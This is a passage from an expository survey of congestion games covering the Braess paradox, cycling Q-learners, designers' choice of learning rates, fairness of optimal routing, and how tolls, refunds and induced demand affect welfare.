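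Other learning rules are more stable. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, found that giving exponentially less weight to older outcomes can prevent chaos among learners choosing between two roads. Anagnostides and Sandholm proved that a family of no-regret algorithms approaches equilibrium in large games, provided that a smoothness argument shows the equilibria becoming fully efficient fast enough as players are added. Even then, the guarantee may cover only almost all of the players, and the rest can still have much to gain by switching. Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan, in *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, showed that exploration brings a smooth form of Q-learning close to an equilibrium in network games. The Q-learners in the Braess simulations follow a different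 rule and switch abruptly whenever one estimate overtakes another.

### Why Q-learners can beat the equilibrium

In *Counter-Intuitive Effects of Q-Learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* (Carissimo, 2024), 100 Q-learners on the Braess network cycled instead of settling at universal crossing, and their average latency was below the equilibrium level. Small, constant exploration rates produced this effect, and ε = 0.01 worked best. In the paper on cycles, Carissimo and colleagues kept this exploration rate and varied the learning rate α. They ran 40 simulations for each combination of settings, each with 100 learners and 100,000 rounds.

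Average latency in these simulations drops suddenly from near the equilibrium towards the optimum, then slowly rises again. The same pattern appears in economics as Edgeworth cycles, in which competing firms gradually undercut each other's prices until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again.

Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to a Q-learner's delay in updating its estimates for routes it isn't taking. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how stale estimates can produce both the sudden drop and the slow return.

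1. A learner last went up when half the players were crossing. The trip took 1.75, and the learner's estimate for up has been close to −1.75 ever since. It now crosses.
2. The crossing share rises to 0.8, so crossing takes 1.8 and up looks better. In fact, up now takes 1.9. If the learner were the only one to switch, it would soon find this out and go back to crossing.
3. But all the crossing learners have just had the same latency, and many have similar outdated estimates. They leave within a few rounds of each other, and the crossing share falls to, say, 0.2. Up now takes only 1.6, so the learners that switched are pleasantly surprised and stay.
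4. Crossing now takes 1.2, but these learners still estimate it at about −1.8. They find out only by exploring. With ε = 0.01, each of them tries crossing about once in 300 rounds.
5. When a learner with α = 0.6 does try it, its estimate jumps from −1.8 to −1.44 and it keeps crossing. One by one the others make the same discovery, and the average latency rises until the next mass departure.

In step 3, every learner that leaves the crossing route makes a mistake, since staying would have given it a shorter trip. Together, these mistakes make the roads faster for everyone. Carissimo and colleagues call this result tacit collusion, though it is collusion only in its effects, since no learner aims at it or observes the others.

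The learning rate affects both the length of the cycles and the average latency. Cycles are short at α = 0.7, with a steep climb towards the equilibrium level, and long at α = 0.01, with flat stretches close to equilibrium. Average latency was lowest for α between about 0.6 and 0.8, whether the learners started with random estimates or with estimates that led all of them to cross. One likely reason is that fast learners react to a bad trip at the same time, while slow learners leave one after another and each finds the other roads still slow.

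The players need little coordination to get an average latency below 2. If all 100 picked routes at random, about a third would cross and the average latency would be about 1.56, close to the optimum of 1.5. The cycles are remarkable because the learners take the route that looks best to them 99 per cent of the time and still do better than the equilibrium. The evidence so far comes from simulations of one small network with three routes.

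When learners also update their estimates for unchosen routes, at a rate β close to α, the cycles disappear and average latency rises. This fits the delay explanation. A learner with up-to-date estimates would know in step 2 that up takes 1.9, so it would keep crossing, and would know in step 4 that crossing takes 1.2, so it would return to crossing at once. This information helps each learner that has it, and Carissimo and colleagues found that using it is always a best response. They suggest that the network's operator might do well to delay or withhold it. Doing so would make traffic faster on average by keeping drivers from finding their own quickest routes, and many drivers would reasonably object to that.

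### The choice of a learning rate

If average latency depends on the learning rate, the choice of rate matters to the people who build the learners. Carissimo and colleagues treat this choice as a game of its own. Each learner has a separate designer, who sets its learning rate α before the first round. The learners then play the Braess game for 100,000 rounds, and each designer wants the lowest average latency for their own learner. This setup can be used to study which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other.

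If all the designers must use the same rate, about 0.6 is best for them. But when 99 learners use 0.6, the remaining designer does best with about 0.01. When the others all use a rate below about 0.05, the remaining designer does better with a high rate, such as 0.5. For every shared rate that Carissimo and colleagues tested, a designer could gain by switching to another. The game therefore has no symmetric pure equilibrium, meaning a single rate that every designer would keep if all the others used it.

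They attribute the pattern to noise and drift in the latencies a learner faces. Fast learners change routes often, which makes latencies noisy, so a slow learner gains by averaging out the noise. Among slow learners, latencies are steadier but still drift, and a fast learner can follow the drift more closely. On the Braess network, the slow learner also succeeds for a simpler reason. Crossing is the quickest route in nearly every round, and a long memory makes this easier to recognise. A learner that keeps crossing while the others cycle makes few mistakes and benefits from theirs, with a latency of 1.2 compared with their 1.6.

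The conflict between individual and group therefore recurs among the designers of learners, since each prefers a learner that exploits the others, just as each driver prefers to cross. Carissimo and colleagues expect designers to end up with a mixture of high and low rates and little or no improvement on the Braess equilibrium. They infer this from the best responses to populations in which every learner has the same rate, and did not compute the mixed equilibrium. When they instead drew the other learners' rates at random around an average of 0.5, the best response stayed the same, but fewer rates gave a clear advantage.

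The same thing happened when designers chose the exploration rate ε, with α fixed at 0.6. The best shared value was 0.01, but when all the other learners used it, a designer did better with a higher value, because a learner that explores more detects sooner that crossing has become fast again.

Two caveats apply to these results. Carissimo and colleagues measure a designer's advantage as the gap between their learner's latency and the average in the same simulation, but equilibrium depends on how that latency compares with what the learner would have had by conforming. With 100 learners, the two baselines should be close, but they are not identical. More importantly, the designers can change only one setting. If a designer could also build a learner that always crosses, a population of such learners would be a symmetric equilibrium, since no rule can achieve a latency below 2 when everyone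 else crosses. The equilibrium is therefore missing because the designers' choices are limited, and allowing more choices would restore the equilibrium of the original game.

Carissimo and colleagues also argue that if selfish designers would not all choose the same high learning rate, then price cycles with high average prices are evidence that the designers colluded. This seems hasty, because firms that buy the same software and keep its default settings would share a learning rate without any agreement. The same could happen on the roads if one company supplied the routing software for most cars, and there a high default rate might help.

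So far, designers have chosen learning rates freely. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos) instead uses different rates to represent commuters' unequal access to resources and information, which raises the question of who gains and who loses.

### More capable players

Players can differ in how complicated a route they can plan, as well as in their learning rate, which determines how they use experience. *On the Impact of Player Capability on Congestion Games* (Yang, Jia and Rinard, 2022) represents each player's plan as a short computer program and defines capability as the size of the largest program the player can use, so a more capable player can do everything a less capable one can, and more. The paper examines how the players' total payoff at equilibrium changes when everyone becomes more capable.

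In one version, players travel through a network where every junction has a default exit, and a program lists the junctions where the player departs from the default. All links have the same latency function. Yang and colleagues proved that latency must be independent of traffic to guarantee that greater capability never makes things worse, whatever the network. Part of the proof uses a network much like Braess's. Players who can make only one choice take either the upper or the lower road. Once they can make two, they can also use a connecting link, and in one equilibrium they all use it and are slower than before.

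The effect can also go the other way, and another of their games shows exactly when. Two players each draw a path from left to right across a map with two rows. Each row has M + 1 gold sites and M mines in alternating order, arranged so that a player can avoid a mine by changing rows. A path can have at most b straight segments, so b measures capability. A gold site is worth 1 to a player who visits it alone and ρ to each player if both visit, with ρ below one half. A mine costs the same whether one player hits it or both. If μ is the negative payoff from a mine and lies between −2 + ρ and −ρ, then every equilibrium has the same total payoff,

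(2M + 1)(1 + μ) + 2(1 − ρ) + (2ρ − μ − 1)b,

as long as b is at most 2M + 1. With more segments than that, the total is (4M + 4)ρ.

Whether extra capability helps therefore depends on the sign of 2ρ − μ − 1. The table gives the total for M = 10 and ρ = 0.2.

| Payoff from a mine (μ) | b = 1 | b = 21 | b = 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4 | 10 | 8.8 |
| −0.6 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| −0.3 | 16 | 10 | 8.8 |

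With one segment, each player stays in one row, collects all its gold alone and hits all its mines. With more segments, players can avoid mines, which doesn't hurt the other player. They can also visit gold sites in the other player's row, and each visit gains them 0.2 but reduces the other player's payoff by 0.8. The total payoff rises if the penalty for hitting mines is large enough that avoiding them outweighs the gold the players take from each other, and falls if it is small. Once both can draw any path, they both visit every gold site and avoid every mine, for a total of 8.8. Two players who cooperated could get 22 by avoiding the mines and dividing the gold sites between them.

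Yang and colleagues separate competitive gains, which come at other players' expense, from non-competitive ones. The distinction also applies to roads. A driver who learns to avoid a pointless detour on an empty road harms nobody, but a driver who discovers the connecting link in the Braess network saves time by slowing others down. They compare equilibria in which all players are equally capable, so their results don't show what a player gains by becoming more capable when the others don't, or whether learners would reach these equilibria.

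## Who bears the cost of a lower average?

On the Braess network at full traffic, the even split lowers every player's latency from 2 to 1.5. Planners would therefore choose this split whether they wanted to minimize the average latency or the longest one. On many other networks, minimizing the average requires some players to take a longer trip than they would at equilibrium.

### Two roads that divide the standards

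Suppose one road always takes 1.5 units of time and the other takes x, the share of players using it. At equilibrium everybody uses the second road, and each trip takes 1. Average latency is x² + 1.5(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.75, where it equals 0.9375. Three quarters of the players then take 0.75, which is 0.25 less than at equilibrium, while the remaining quarter take 1.5, which is 0.5 more. Averaged over all players, the savings are 0.1875 and the losses are 0.125, so average latency falls by 0.0625.

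A planner minimizing average latency would send a quarter of the players to the slow road. But any use of that road raises the slowest trip from 1 to 1.5, so a planner minimizing the latency of the worst-off player would leave everyone at equilibrium.

In the bridge and freeway example, nobody was worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium, because the freeway took exactly as long as the full bridge. If the full bridge takes 1 and the freeway instead takes s, with s between 1 and 2, the optimum sends a share 1 − s/2 of the players to the freeway. Each of them travels for s − 1 longer than at equilibrium, and the average falls by (1 − s/2)². As s rises towards 2, fewer players lose, each of them loses more, and the fall in the average shrinks to zero. At s = 1.9, one player in twenty takes nearly twice as long, and the average falls by a quarter of one per cent.

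### How slow an optimal route can be

In *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, Roughgarden used this example with s just below 2 and remarked that "these martyrs may not appreciate a doubling of their travel time". He proved that, with linear latencies and a single origin and destination, no player takes more than twice as long when average latency is minimized as at equilibrium. If latencies are polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, the limit is a factor of p + 1, so the factor can be close to 5 when p = 4.

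No route in use at the optimum takes more than γ times the equilibrium latency L, where γ is the largest possible ratio between a link's marginal cost, ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), and its latency, ℓ(x). For linear latencies, γ is 2. Every route in use at the optimum has the same marginal cost M, so the latency of each lies between M/γ and M. If one of these routes took more than γL, M would also be more than γL, and even the fastest route in use would take more than L. Everyone would then be slower than at equilibrium, so the arrangement could not be optimal.

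Because all the latencies lie between M/γ and M, the slowest route in use also takes at most γ times as long as the fastest. *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2007) proves this for networks with any number of origins and destinations, comparing only players who make the same trip. In real networks, some drivers at the optimum may spend nearly twice as long as others travelling between the same two places, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021).

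These limits use different comparisons. A player on the slow road might compare their trip with the fastest trip others are making or with their own trip at equilibrium. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, add a third measure, the average travel time divided by the fastest. They argue that a single outlier can determine the result when a measure is based on the slowest trip. All three measures have the same worst case, γ, but they can differ widely on a given network. The table applies them to the two roads for several values of the constant latency.

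| Constant road takes | Average, equilibrium → optimum | Players slower than at equilibrium | Slowest ÷ fastest | Slowest ÷ equilibrium | Average ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.19 | none | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 → 0.75 | none | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 → 0.9375 | 25% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 | 1 → 0.9975 | 5% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.05 |

In the first row, a tenth of the players have their travel time halved and the rest keep their old travel time. The new measure is 1.9, though nobody has lost anything. In the last row it is only 1.05, though one player in twenty has a trip that takes longer by almost the full equilibrium travel time. The measure reflects how much the typical player might envy the luckiest, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone has made a sacrifice.

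Comparing trips with the fastest one can also miss a sacrifice. Su and colleagues describe a network with two groups of players. At the optimum, everyone in one group switches to a route that takes 1.5 times as long as their trip at equilibrium. Since the whole group takes the same route, the ratio of its slowest trip to its fastest is 1.

### Minimising the slowest trip

The equilibrium isn't always best by the worst-off standard. Su and colleagues consider the Braess network with three quarters of its usual traffic, where each of the three standards selects a different outcome. At equilibrium, everyone crosses and has a latency of 1.5. The average-latency optimum sends a third of the players along each route, which gives the crossers a latency of 1 and the others 1.5, for an average of about 1.33. If nobody crosses and the players split evenly between up and down, everyone has a latency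 of 1.375. This is the lowest possible latency for the slowest trip, but the average is about 3 per cent above the optimum. Whether the two social standards agree on the Braess network therefore depends on the amount of traffic.

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines the term in its title as the relative loss of efficiency when a planner insists on a fair allocation. Measured as added delay, that loss is about 3 per cent in the lighter Braess game and about 7 per cent on the two roads, where the average rises from 0.9375 to 1.

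For linear latencies and a single origin and destination, Correa and colleagues proved that minimising the slowest trip's time raises the average to at most 4/3 of its lowest value, while minimising the average raises the slowest trip's time to at most twice its lowest value. At equilibrium, both the average and the slowest trip's time are within 4/3 of their lowest values. The bound on the slowest trip follows because all trips take equally long at equilibrium. The slowest trip therefore takes the average time, which is at most 4/3 of the lowest average, and the lowest average can't exceed the lowest possible time for the slowest trip.

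With linear latencies, a planner can always find an arrangement that makes the slowest trip as short as possible and gives everyone the same latency. With steeper latencies, it can be impossible to do both. Correa and colleagues give an example in which every trip has two stages. At each stage, a player chooses between a road that takes x² and one that takes 1.5x² + 1, where x is the share of players on that road.

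| Arrangement | Slowest trip | Average | Slowest ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest trip minimised | 1.60 | 1.42 | 2.22 |
| Average minimised, slow stages shared out | 1.62 | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| Average minimised, slow stages concentrated | 2.29 | 1.37 | 2.40 |
| Equilibrium | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

All trips take equally long at equilibrium, but every player would be faster under the arrangement in the first row. A low ratio of slowest to fastest trip is therefore a poor target by itself. The second row seems the most attractive of the four because its average is the lowest possible and its slowest trip is only about 1 per cent longer than the minimum.

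Every road carries the same traffic in the second row as in the third, and the rows differ only in which players use which roads. This is easier to see in a simpler network. Suppose each of two stages has one road that takes 1 and one that takes x, the share of players using it, and half the players use each road. If the same half take both congestible roads, their trips take 1 and everyone else's take 2. If each player takes one road of each kind, every trip takes 1.5. The average is 1.5 and the traffic counts are the same in both cases, so a planner who looks only at the counts can't tell them apart.

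Sharing out the slow stages is easy with two stages but hard in general. Correa and colleagues proved that minimising the travel time of the slowest trip is NP-hard even with linear latencies and a single origin and destination, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The problem remains hard when the planner already knows how much traffic each road should carry and only has to divide it into routes.

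When players have different origins, the equilibrium's guarantee for the worst off no longer holds. Correa and colleagues describe a line of n towns that all send traffic to one destination, with each town sending far more than the next one out. Every stretch has a constant road that takes 1 and a congestible road that the local traffic alone would slow to 1. At equilibrium the locals fill the congestible road, so travellers from the farthest town take 1 on each stretch, for a total of n. If travellers from every town used the constant road for their first stretch and the congestible roads after that, all trips could take little more than 1. The locals would lose almost nothing by switching to the constant road, but they have no reason to do so.

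### Capping the sacrifice

One way to protect players on the slow road is to limit how slow their trips may be. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2005), in *System-optimal routing of traffic flows with user constraints in networks with congestion*, minimise total travel time while excluding routes much longer than the shortest one. They found that, on real networks, this approach performed better than the equilibrium and was fairer than the unrestricted optimum.

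Jahn and colleagues measure the length of a route by a quantity fixed in advance, such as its physical length or its travel time on empty roads. A fixed measure can miss differences in actual travel time. If the roads in the two-road example have equal physical length, any cap on length permits the full optimum, although one trip takes twice as long as the other. Jalota and colleagues raise this objection, and also report that the algorithm of Jahn and colleagues produced total travel times well above the equilibrium for some levels of the cap. Equilibrium travel times are a better fixed measure. In *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, Schulz (2006) showed that the capped optimum is efficient and fair when route length is defined by equilibrium travel time.

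Jalota and colleagues cap the ratio between actual travel times. If no route in use may take more than 1.6 times as long as the fastest, then on the two roads 1.5/x can be at most 1.6, so x must be at least 0.9375. The best arrangement under this cap has x = 0.9375 and an average travel time of about 0.973. One player in sixteen takes the slow road, compared with one in four in the best arrangement without the cap, and the population keeps about 44 per cent of the possible gain.

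Capping the ratio of the slowest trip to the fastest at 1.6 moves people onto the fast road, which raises its travel time from 0.75 to 0.9375. Fewer people take the slow road, but their trip still takes 1.5. With a cap of 1.5 or less, nobody may use the slow road and everyone is back at equilibrium. A cap of 1.6 on the ratio of the slowest trip to the equilibrium trip would permit the full optimum, because the slow road takes only 1.5 times as long as the equilibrium trip. The same cap on the ratio of the average trip to the fastest would also permit it.

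Because of this looser treatment, Su and colleagues can prove that a cap on their average measure never gives a higher total latency than the same cap on the ratio of slowest to fastest. In their tests on four standard networks, the average measure gave a strictly lower total at every cap level, apart from one data point. The lower total comes from permitting larger differences between individual trips.

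Finding the best arrangement under a cap on actual travel times is generally intractable, so Jalota and colleagues use a shortcut. Recall that the equilibrium minimises the potential Φ and the optimum minimises total latency C. They minimise a mixture of the two,

αC + (1 − α)Φ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. They solve this for many values of α and keep the lowest total latency that satisfies the cap. The result can't have a higher total latency than the equilibrium. If it did, the equilibrium would do better on C and at least as well on Φ, and would have won the minimisation.

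A planner can reach the mixture's minimum by charging a fraction α of the marginal-cost toll, because players who face ℓ(x) + α · x · ℓ′(x) on every link settle there. On the two roads, players are indifferent when x + αx = 1.5, so α = 0.6 gives x = 0.9375. The toll on the congestible road is then 0.5625, the difference between 0.9375 and 1.5. For two-road networks, Jalota and colleagues proved that some value of α always gives the exact optimum under the cap. On larger networks the method is approximate, but they guarantee a ratio of at most β if α is no more than (β − 1)/m, where m is the highest power of traffic in any latency function. For fourth-power roads and a cap of 1.6, the guarantee covers α only up to 0.15, though the actual ratios in their tests stayed well below the guaranteed limit.

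Jalota and colleagues applied the method to six road networks, including Anaheim, Sioux Falls and three districts of Berlin. They report that it can halve the level of unfairness while increasing total travel time by at most 2 per cent. On these networks, much of the inequality at the optimum therefore saves very little travel time. The tests assume that drivers follow the computed routes. With tolls, a driver who stays on the fast road also pays for it, and how this affects drivers who value their time differently is a question for the study of welfare.

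### Taking turns

The other reply keeps the full optimum but rotates who takes the slow road. If each player in the two-road game takes the slow road every fourth day, their latencies over four days are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, an average of 0.9375. Everyone does better on average than at the equilibrium, where each trip takes 1. The slowest trip on any given day is still 1.5, so a planner who cares about the worst off must decide whether to judge single days or longer periods.

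A player due on the slow road can save 0.75 by taking the fast road instead, and one small player's switch barely slows the others. Switching is therefore the best response whenever a player's turn on the slow road comes, and a player who always switches averages 0.75. If enough players do this, traffic returns to equilibrium.

As with the Braess network, repetition could in principle sustain the better arrangement. Suppose that everyone would go back to the fast road for good after a single refusal. A player whose turn it is to take the slow road would then weigh saving 0.75 that day against a delay of 1 on every later trip. Taking the slow road is worthwhile if the player values each day's delay at no less than about 89 per cent of the previous day's. But with very many small players, a single refusal doesn't show in the traffic, so the others can't respond to it unless someone records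 who went where.

Karma and artificial-currency schemes, which Michailidis and colleagues list among earlier work on fairness in congestion games, use such records. Players spend credits to get priority and earn them by giving way, and the credits have no use outside the scheme. On the two roads, a trip on the fast road could use one credit and a trip on the slow road could earn three. A player who can't go into debt can then take the fast road on at most three days in four, which is the optimal share. The fast road is still quicker today, but taking it uses up a credit that the player could have spent tomorrow.

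If everyone started with three credits and spent them right away, the fast road would be full for three days and empty on the fourth, and the average latency would be 1.125, worse than at equilibrium. A planner could prevent this by giving players different starting balances. Unlike players in a fixed rotation, players who can choose their days can also save credits for a trip that matters to them.

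It also matters whether players may sell credits for money. Jalota and colleagues mention tradable credits, which drivers buy and sell in a market, as an alternative to tolls. Such a market can produce the same traffic on each road, but a driver who could afford enough credits would never have to take the slow road, so the scheme would no longer divide the slow trips equally.

A basic Q-learner would not take turns on its own. Its estimates for the two roads would be close to −0.75 and −1.5, so it would choose the first every day except when exploring. To save credits for later, it would need to observe its balance as part of its state and give weight to future rewards. Otherwise, it would spend each credit as soon as it had one.

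### When some players learn faster

So far a planner has decided who gets the slow trips. When players learn for themselves, differences between them can decide it instead. Small two-player games provide some evidence that learning serves efficiency better than fairness. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested five algorithms in games where the players preferred different outcomes. The sum of the players' payoffs came within 5 per cent of its maximum in about 70 per cent of runs. The product of their payoffs, which is large only if neither player does badly, came within 5 per cent of its maximum in just over 60 per cent. The two rates were equal when the players wanted the same outcome.

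Michailidis and colleagues studied the question in congestion games, with 200 Q-learners divided equally between two origins and travelling to one destination. They use two measures:

- The Price of Learning is the expected total latency of the learners at a given time, divided by the lowest possible total. Unlike the price of anarchy, it applies while players are still learning.
- Source disparity is the average latency of players from the first origin minus that of players from the second. At zero, neither origin has an advantage, though trips from the same origin can still differ.

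In one set of simulations, all the learners had the same learning rate. In another, the rates averaged 0.2 but differed by origin, with ratios of up to 5 to 1 in either direction (about 0.33 for one group and 0.07 for the other). Exploration started high and decayed in the same way for all learners. Michailidis and colleagues ran each simulation 40 times, for 10,000 rounds each time.

The first network is a Braess network with two origins, each joined to one of the middle points by a congestible link and to the other by a constant-latency link. With equal learning rates, total latency settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and source disparity fluctuated around zero. With unequal rates, the faster learners had shorter trips throughout. This gap appeared after the connecting link opened and grew with the difference in learning rates. The Price of Learning stayed about the same, so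 monitoring only the average would not have revealed the gap.

Michailidis and colleagues report a total equilibrium latency of 300 without the connecting link and 400 with it, and an optimum of 300 in both cases. But with 100 players at each origin, their stated latency functions give an equilibrium total of 400 with or without the link and an optimum of 350, so the link does no harm at equilibrium. The simulations may have used other functions. The lasting advantage of the faster learners is therefore better supported than any claim about how much of it the link causes.

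The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro in which passengers travel from the west and the east to Central station. The latency of each link doubles when all the passengers use it. Michailidis and colleagues compare the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the current network, and a possible future one with a link from the west to Amstel station. In all three, the equilibrium also minimizes average latency, and each expansion improves both measures.

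| Network | Total latency at equilibrium | Source disparity at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With the west–Amstel link as well | 6,648 | 4.52 |

Learners with equal learning rates reached the lowest total latency after a long inefficient period. Those with unequal rates also reached it on the first two networks, but took thousands of rounds under the most extreme ratios. The faster learners' advantage faded with time on the oldest network but could last on the current one. When passengers from the east learned faster, those from the west ended up with longer trips than at the equilibrium or the optimum, even though total latency was as low as possible. As in the two-stage example, this can happen because different people can fill the same places on the same links without changing the total.

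On the future network, the third version of the metro, some combinations of learning rates kept the Price of Learning above 1 even at the end of the simulations. Inequality therefore left efficiency almost unchanged on the Braess network and the first two versions of the metro, but not in every case on the third. The future network would have the smallest disparity at equilibrium, but learners also reached equilibrium least reliably there.

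Michailidis and colleagues use the learning rate as a stand-in for resources, citing research that people in poorer neighbourhoods explore less and that people with more resources tolerate more risk. But that evidence concerns exploration, which their simulations hold equal across groups. A high learning rate is also not always an advantage. When Carissimo and colleagues simulated the ordinary Braess network, a single slow learner among 99 fast ones did best. Whether fast learning helps depends on the network, on exploration and on how the other players learn.

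Michailidis and colleagues suggest protecting slower learners through targeted communication, real-time travel information and opening new lines in phases. On the metro, where the equilibrium is also the optimum, better information could reduce both delay and inequality. On a Braess network, reducing one may conflict with reducing the other, because Q-learners there have a lower average delay than at equilibrium only while many of them act on outdated estimates.

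## When does lower average latency fail to mean higher welfare?

Most comparisons so far have taken the trips as given. The same players travel under every arrangement, and a minute is worth the same to each of them. To see why this matters, let player i value a trip at vᵢ and a unit of time at wᵢ, both in money, and let tᵢ be the player's latency. If E is the cost to people who aren't on the road, then

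total welfare = Σᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ · tᵢ) − E,

where the sum covers everyone who travels. Tolls don't appear because they are transfers.

If the same people always travel, the values vᵢ add up to a constant. If wᵢ is also the same for everyone and E is zero, welfare varies only with total latency, so lower average latency always means higher welfare. The same is true of users' surplus if players pay nothing or get their payments back. The simulated learners on the Braess network meet these conditions, but real traffic rarely does.

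### When people can stay at home

Suppose one road has a latency of x, where x is the share of the population that travels, and anyone can stay at home instead. Trip values are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and everyone values a unit of time at 1. When a share x travels, the least valuable trip taken is worth 2 − 2x. Without a toll, people keep joining until that value equals the delay. This happens when 2 − 2x = x, so two thirds of the population travel and each trip takes 2/3.

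When a fraction x of the population travels, their trips are worth 2 − x on average, so total welfare is x(2 − x) − x², or 2x(1 − x). Welfare is 4/9 without a toll and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when half the population travels. At that point, the least keen traveller has a trip worth 1 and a delay of 0.5, so the marginal-cost toll of 0.5 produces this outcome.

Average latency is x, so it falls as people leave the road. A planner who only wanted to minimise it would close the road, reducing welfare to zero.

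Average latency also does not depend on which people travel. Suppose the planner replaces the toll with a lottery that gives travel permits to two thirds of the population. Three quarters of the winners have trips worth more than the delay, so half the population travels, as with the toll. But their trips are worth 1.25 on average, compared with 1.5 under the toll, because the lottery excludes some people with valuable trips.

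| Arrangement | Average latency | Total welfare | Users' surplus, without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Toll of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lottery for permits | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Toll of 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The lottery and the higher toll both reduce average latency and leave total welfare lower than if the planner had done nothing.

### Why traffic comes back

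A faster road attracts trips that people wouldn't otherwise have made, which transport economists call induced demand. If a planner doubles the capacity of the road above, so that its latency is x/2, the original travellers would expect their delay to halve from 2/3 to 1/3. But more people now travel, until 2 − 2x = x/2. The share of people who travel rises to 0.8 and the delay settles at 0.4, so a fifth of the expected saving disappears. Welfare still rises, from 0.44 to 0.64.

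With enough people waiting for a faster trip, the delay could return to its old level. The original travellers would then gain nothing. Neither would the newcomers, since anyone who clearly valued a trip at that delay would already have been making it. (In a real city, some newcomers would come from other roads or other times of day, and those might become faster.)

A toll can keep some of its effect even when traffic returns. The best measurements come from New York, which since January 2025 has charged most passenger cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare speeds in the zone with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other large US cities that estimates speeds without the toll. The toll raised speeds by 15 per cent in the first four months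 and by 10 per cent after that.

Cook and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with drivers returning as they learned that the roads were faster. They contrast it with road building, citing work by Duranton and Turner to note that new roads can induce enough demand to erase the whole gain in speed. With a toll, returning drivers still have to pay, so speeds can settle above their old level.

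The one-road example has the same pattern. When the toll of 0.5 begins, people who expect the old delay of 0.67 travel only if their trip is worth at least 1.17, and the share on the road falls to about 0.42. Once they learn that the road is faster, some return, and traffic settles at 0.5, below its old level of 0.67.

### When tolls count as a cost

The toll of 0.5 raises total welfare, but it makes travellers worse off unless they get the money back. Those who keep travelling save 1/6 in delay and pay 1/2. Those who stop travelling lose the value of their trip minus the old delay. Users' surplus therefore falls from 4/9 to 1/4. On a single road where everyone values time equally, any toll makes travellers worse off before refunds, because it reduces traffic only if it exceeds the value of the time saved.

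*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) follows the usual convention of leaving tolls out of the social cost. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) instead studies settings where nobody can return the money, and defines a player's cost as latency plus tolls.

On the Braess network, marginal-cost tolls produce the even split, but each player's latency plus toll is still 2, the same as without tolls. A toll of 0.5 on the connecting link alone produces the same traffic. A player who crossed would have a latency of 1 and pay 0.5, so crossing offers no advantage. Since nobody uses the link, nobody pays the toll, and each player's cost is 1.5.

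The two schemes give the same average latency, but only the toll on the connecting link increases users' surplus. Cole and colleagues prove that marginal-cost tolls never reduce the sum of latency and payments on a network with linear latencies when all players have the same origin and destination.

The halving argument behind the limit of 4/3 shows that, with linear latencies, marginal-cost tolls leave players no better off at full traffic. Half the traffic with tolls faces the same cost per player as the full traffic without them, and adding the other half can't lower anyone's cost.

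Other tolls can help, but Cole and colleagues show that with linear latencies they never reduce the players' cost more than closing the right links would. The largest possible improvement is a factor of 4/3, as on the Braess network. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for setting tolls can guarantee a cost within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the lowest possible, and charging no tolls already guarantees 4/3.

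When latencies are steeper, marginal-cost tolls can reduce the players' cost on some networks, and well-chosen tolls can reduce it far more than closing links can.

The same analysis applies when the toll is itself a delay, such as a wait at a barrier. Nobody can refund lost time, so the delay reduces total welfare as well as users' surplus. On the Braess network, a barrier that delayed anyone using the connecting link by 0.5 would deter players from crossing without delaying anyone who went up or down. Barriers with the same delay on both congestible links would cancel the whole improvement.

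### Returning the money

An equal refund of the toll revenue can benefit every player if demand is fixed and everyone makes the same trip and values time equally. Under marginal-cost tolls, the sum of latency and toll is the same for all players. With an equal refund, each player's latency plus toll minus refund therefore equals the average latency.

In the earlier two-road example, one road takes 1.5 and the other takes x. A toll of 0.75 on the second road sends a quarter of the players to the slow road. Every player then has a cost of 1.5 before the refund, and the toll raises 0.5625 per player. Refunding this revenue equally lowers everyone's cost to 0.9375, compared with 1 at equilibrium, so the refund fully compensates the players on the slow road for their longer trip.

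When people can stay at home, it matters who receives the refund. In the one-road example, dividing the revenue of 0.25 equally among the whole population gives each person 0.25. People who still travel then have a net cost of 0.75, more than the 0.67 they had without the toll, while people who never travelled gain. If the revenue instead goes only to the two thirds who used to travel, each receives 0.375. Those who still travel then have a net cost of 0.625, and those who stopped receive more than they lost. Everyone who used to travel is better off, and nobody else is worse off.

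This refund has to depend on past trips, not current ones, or it would cancel part of the toll. A learner that expected today's trips to earn a refund tomorrow would also have a reason to travel more.

*When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) studies the harder case in which players differ in income and in how much they value time. The aim is to find tolls and lump-sum refunds that together improve traffic and benefit every user without worsening wealth inequality. Whether giving everyone the same refund is enough depends on how much players differ in the value they place on time.

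### Whose minutes?

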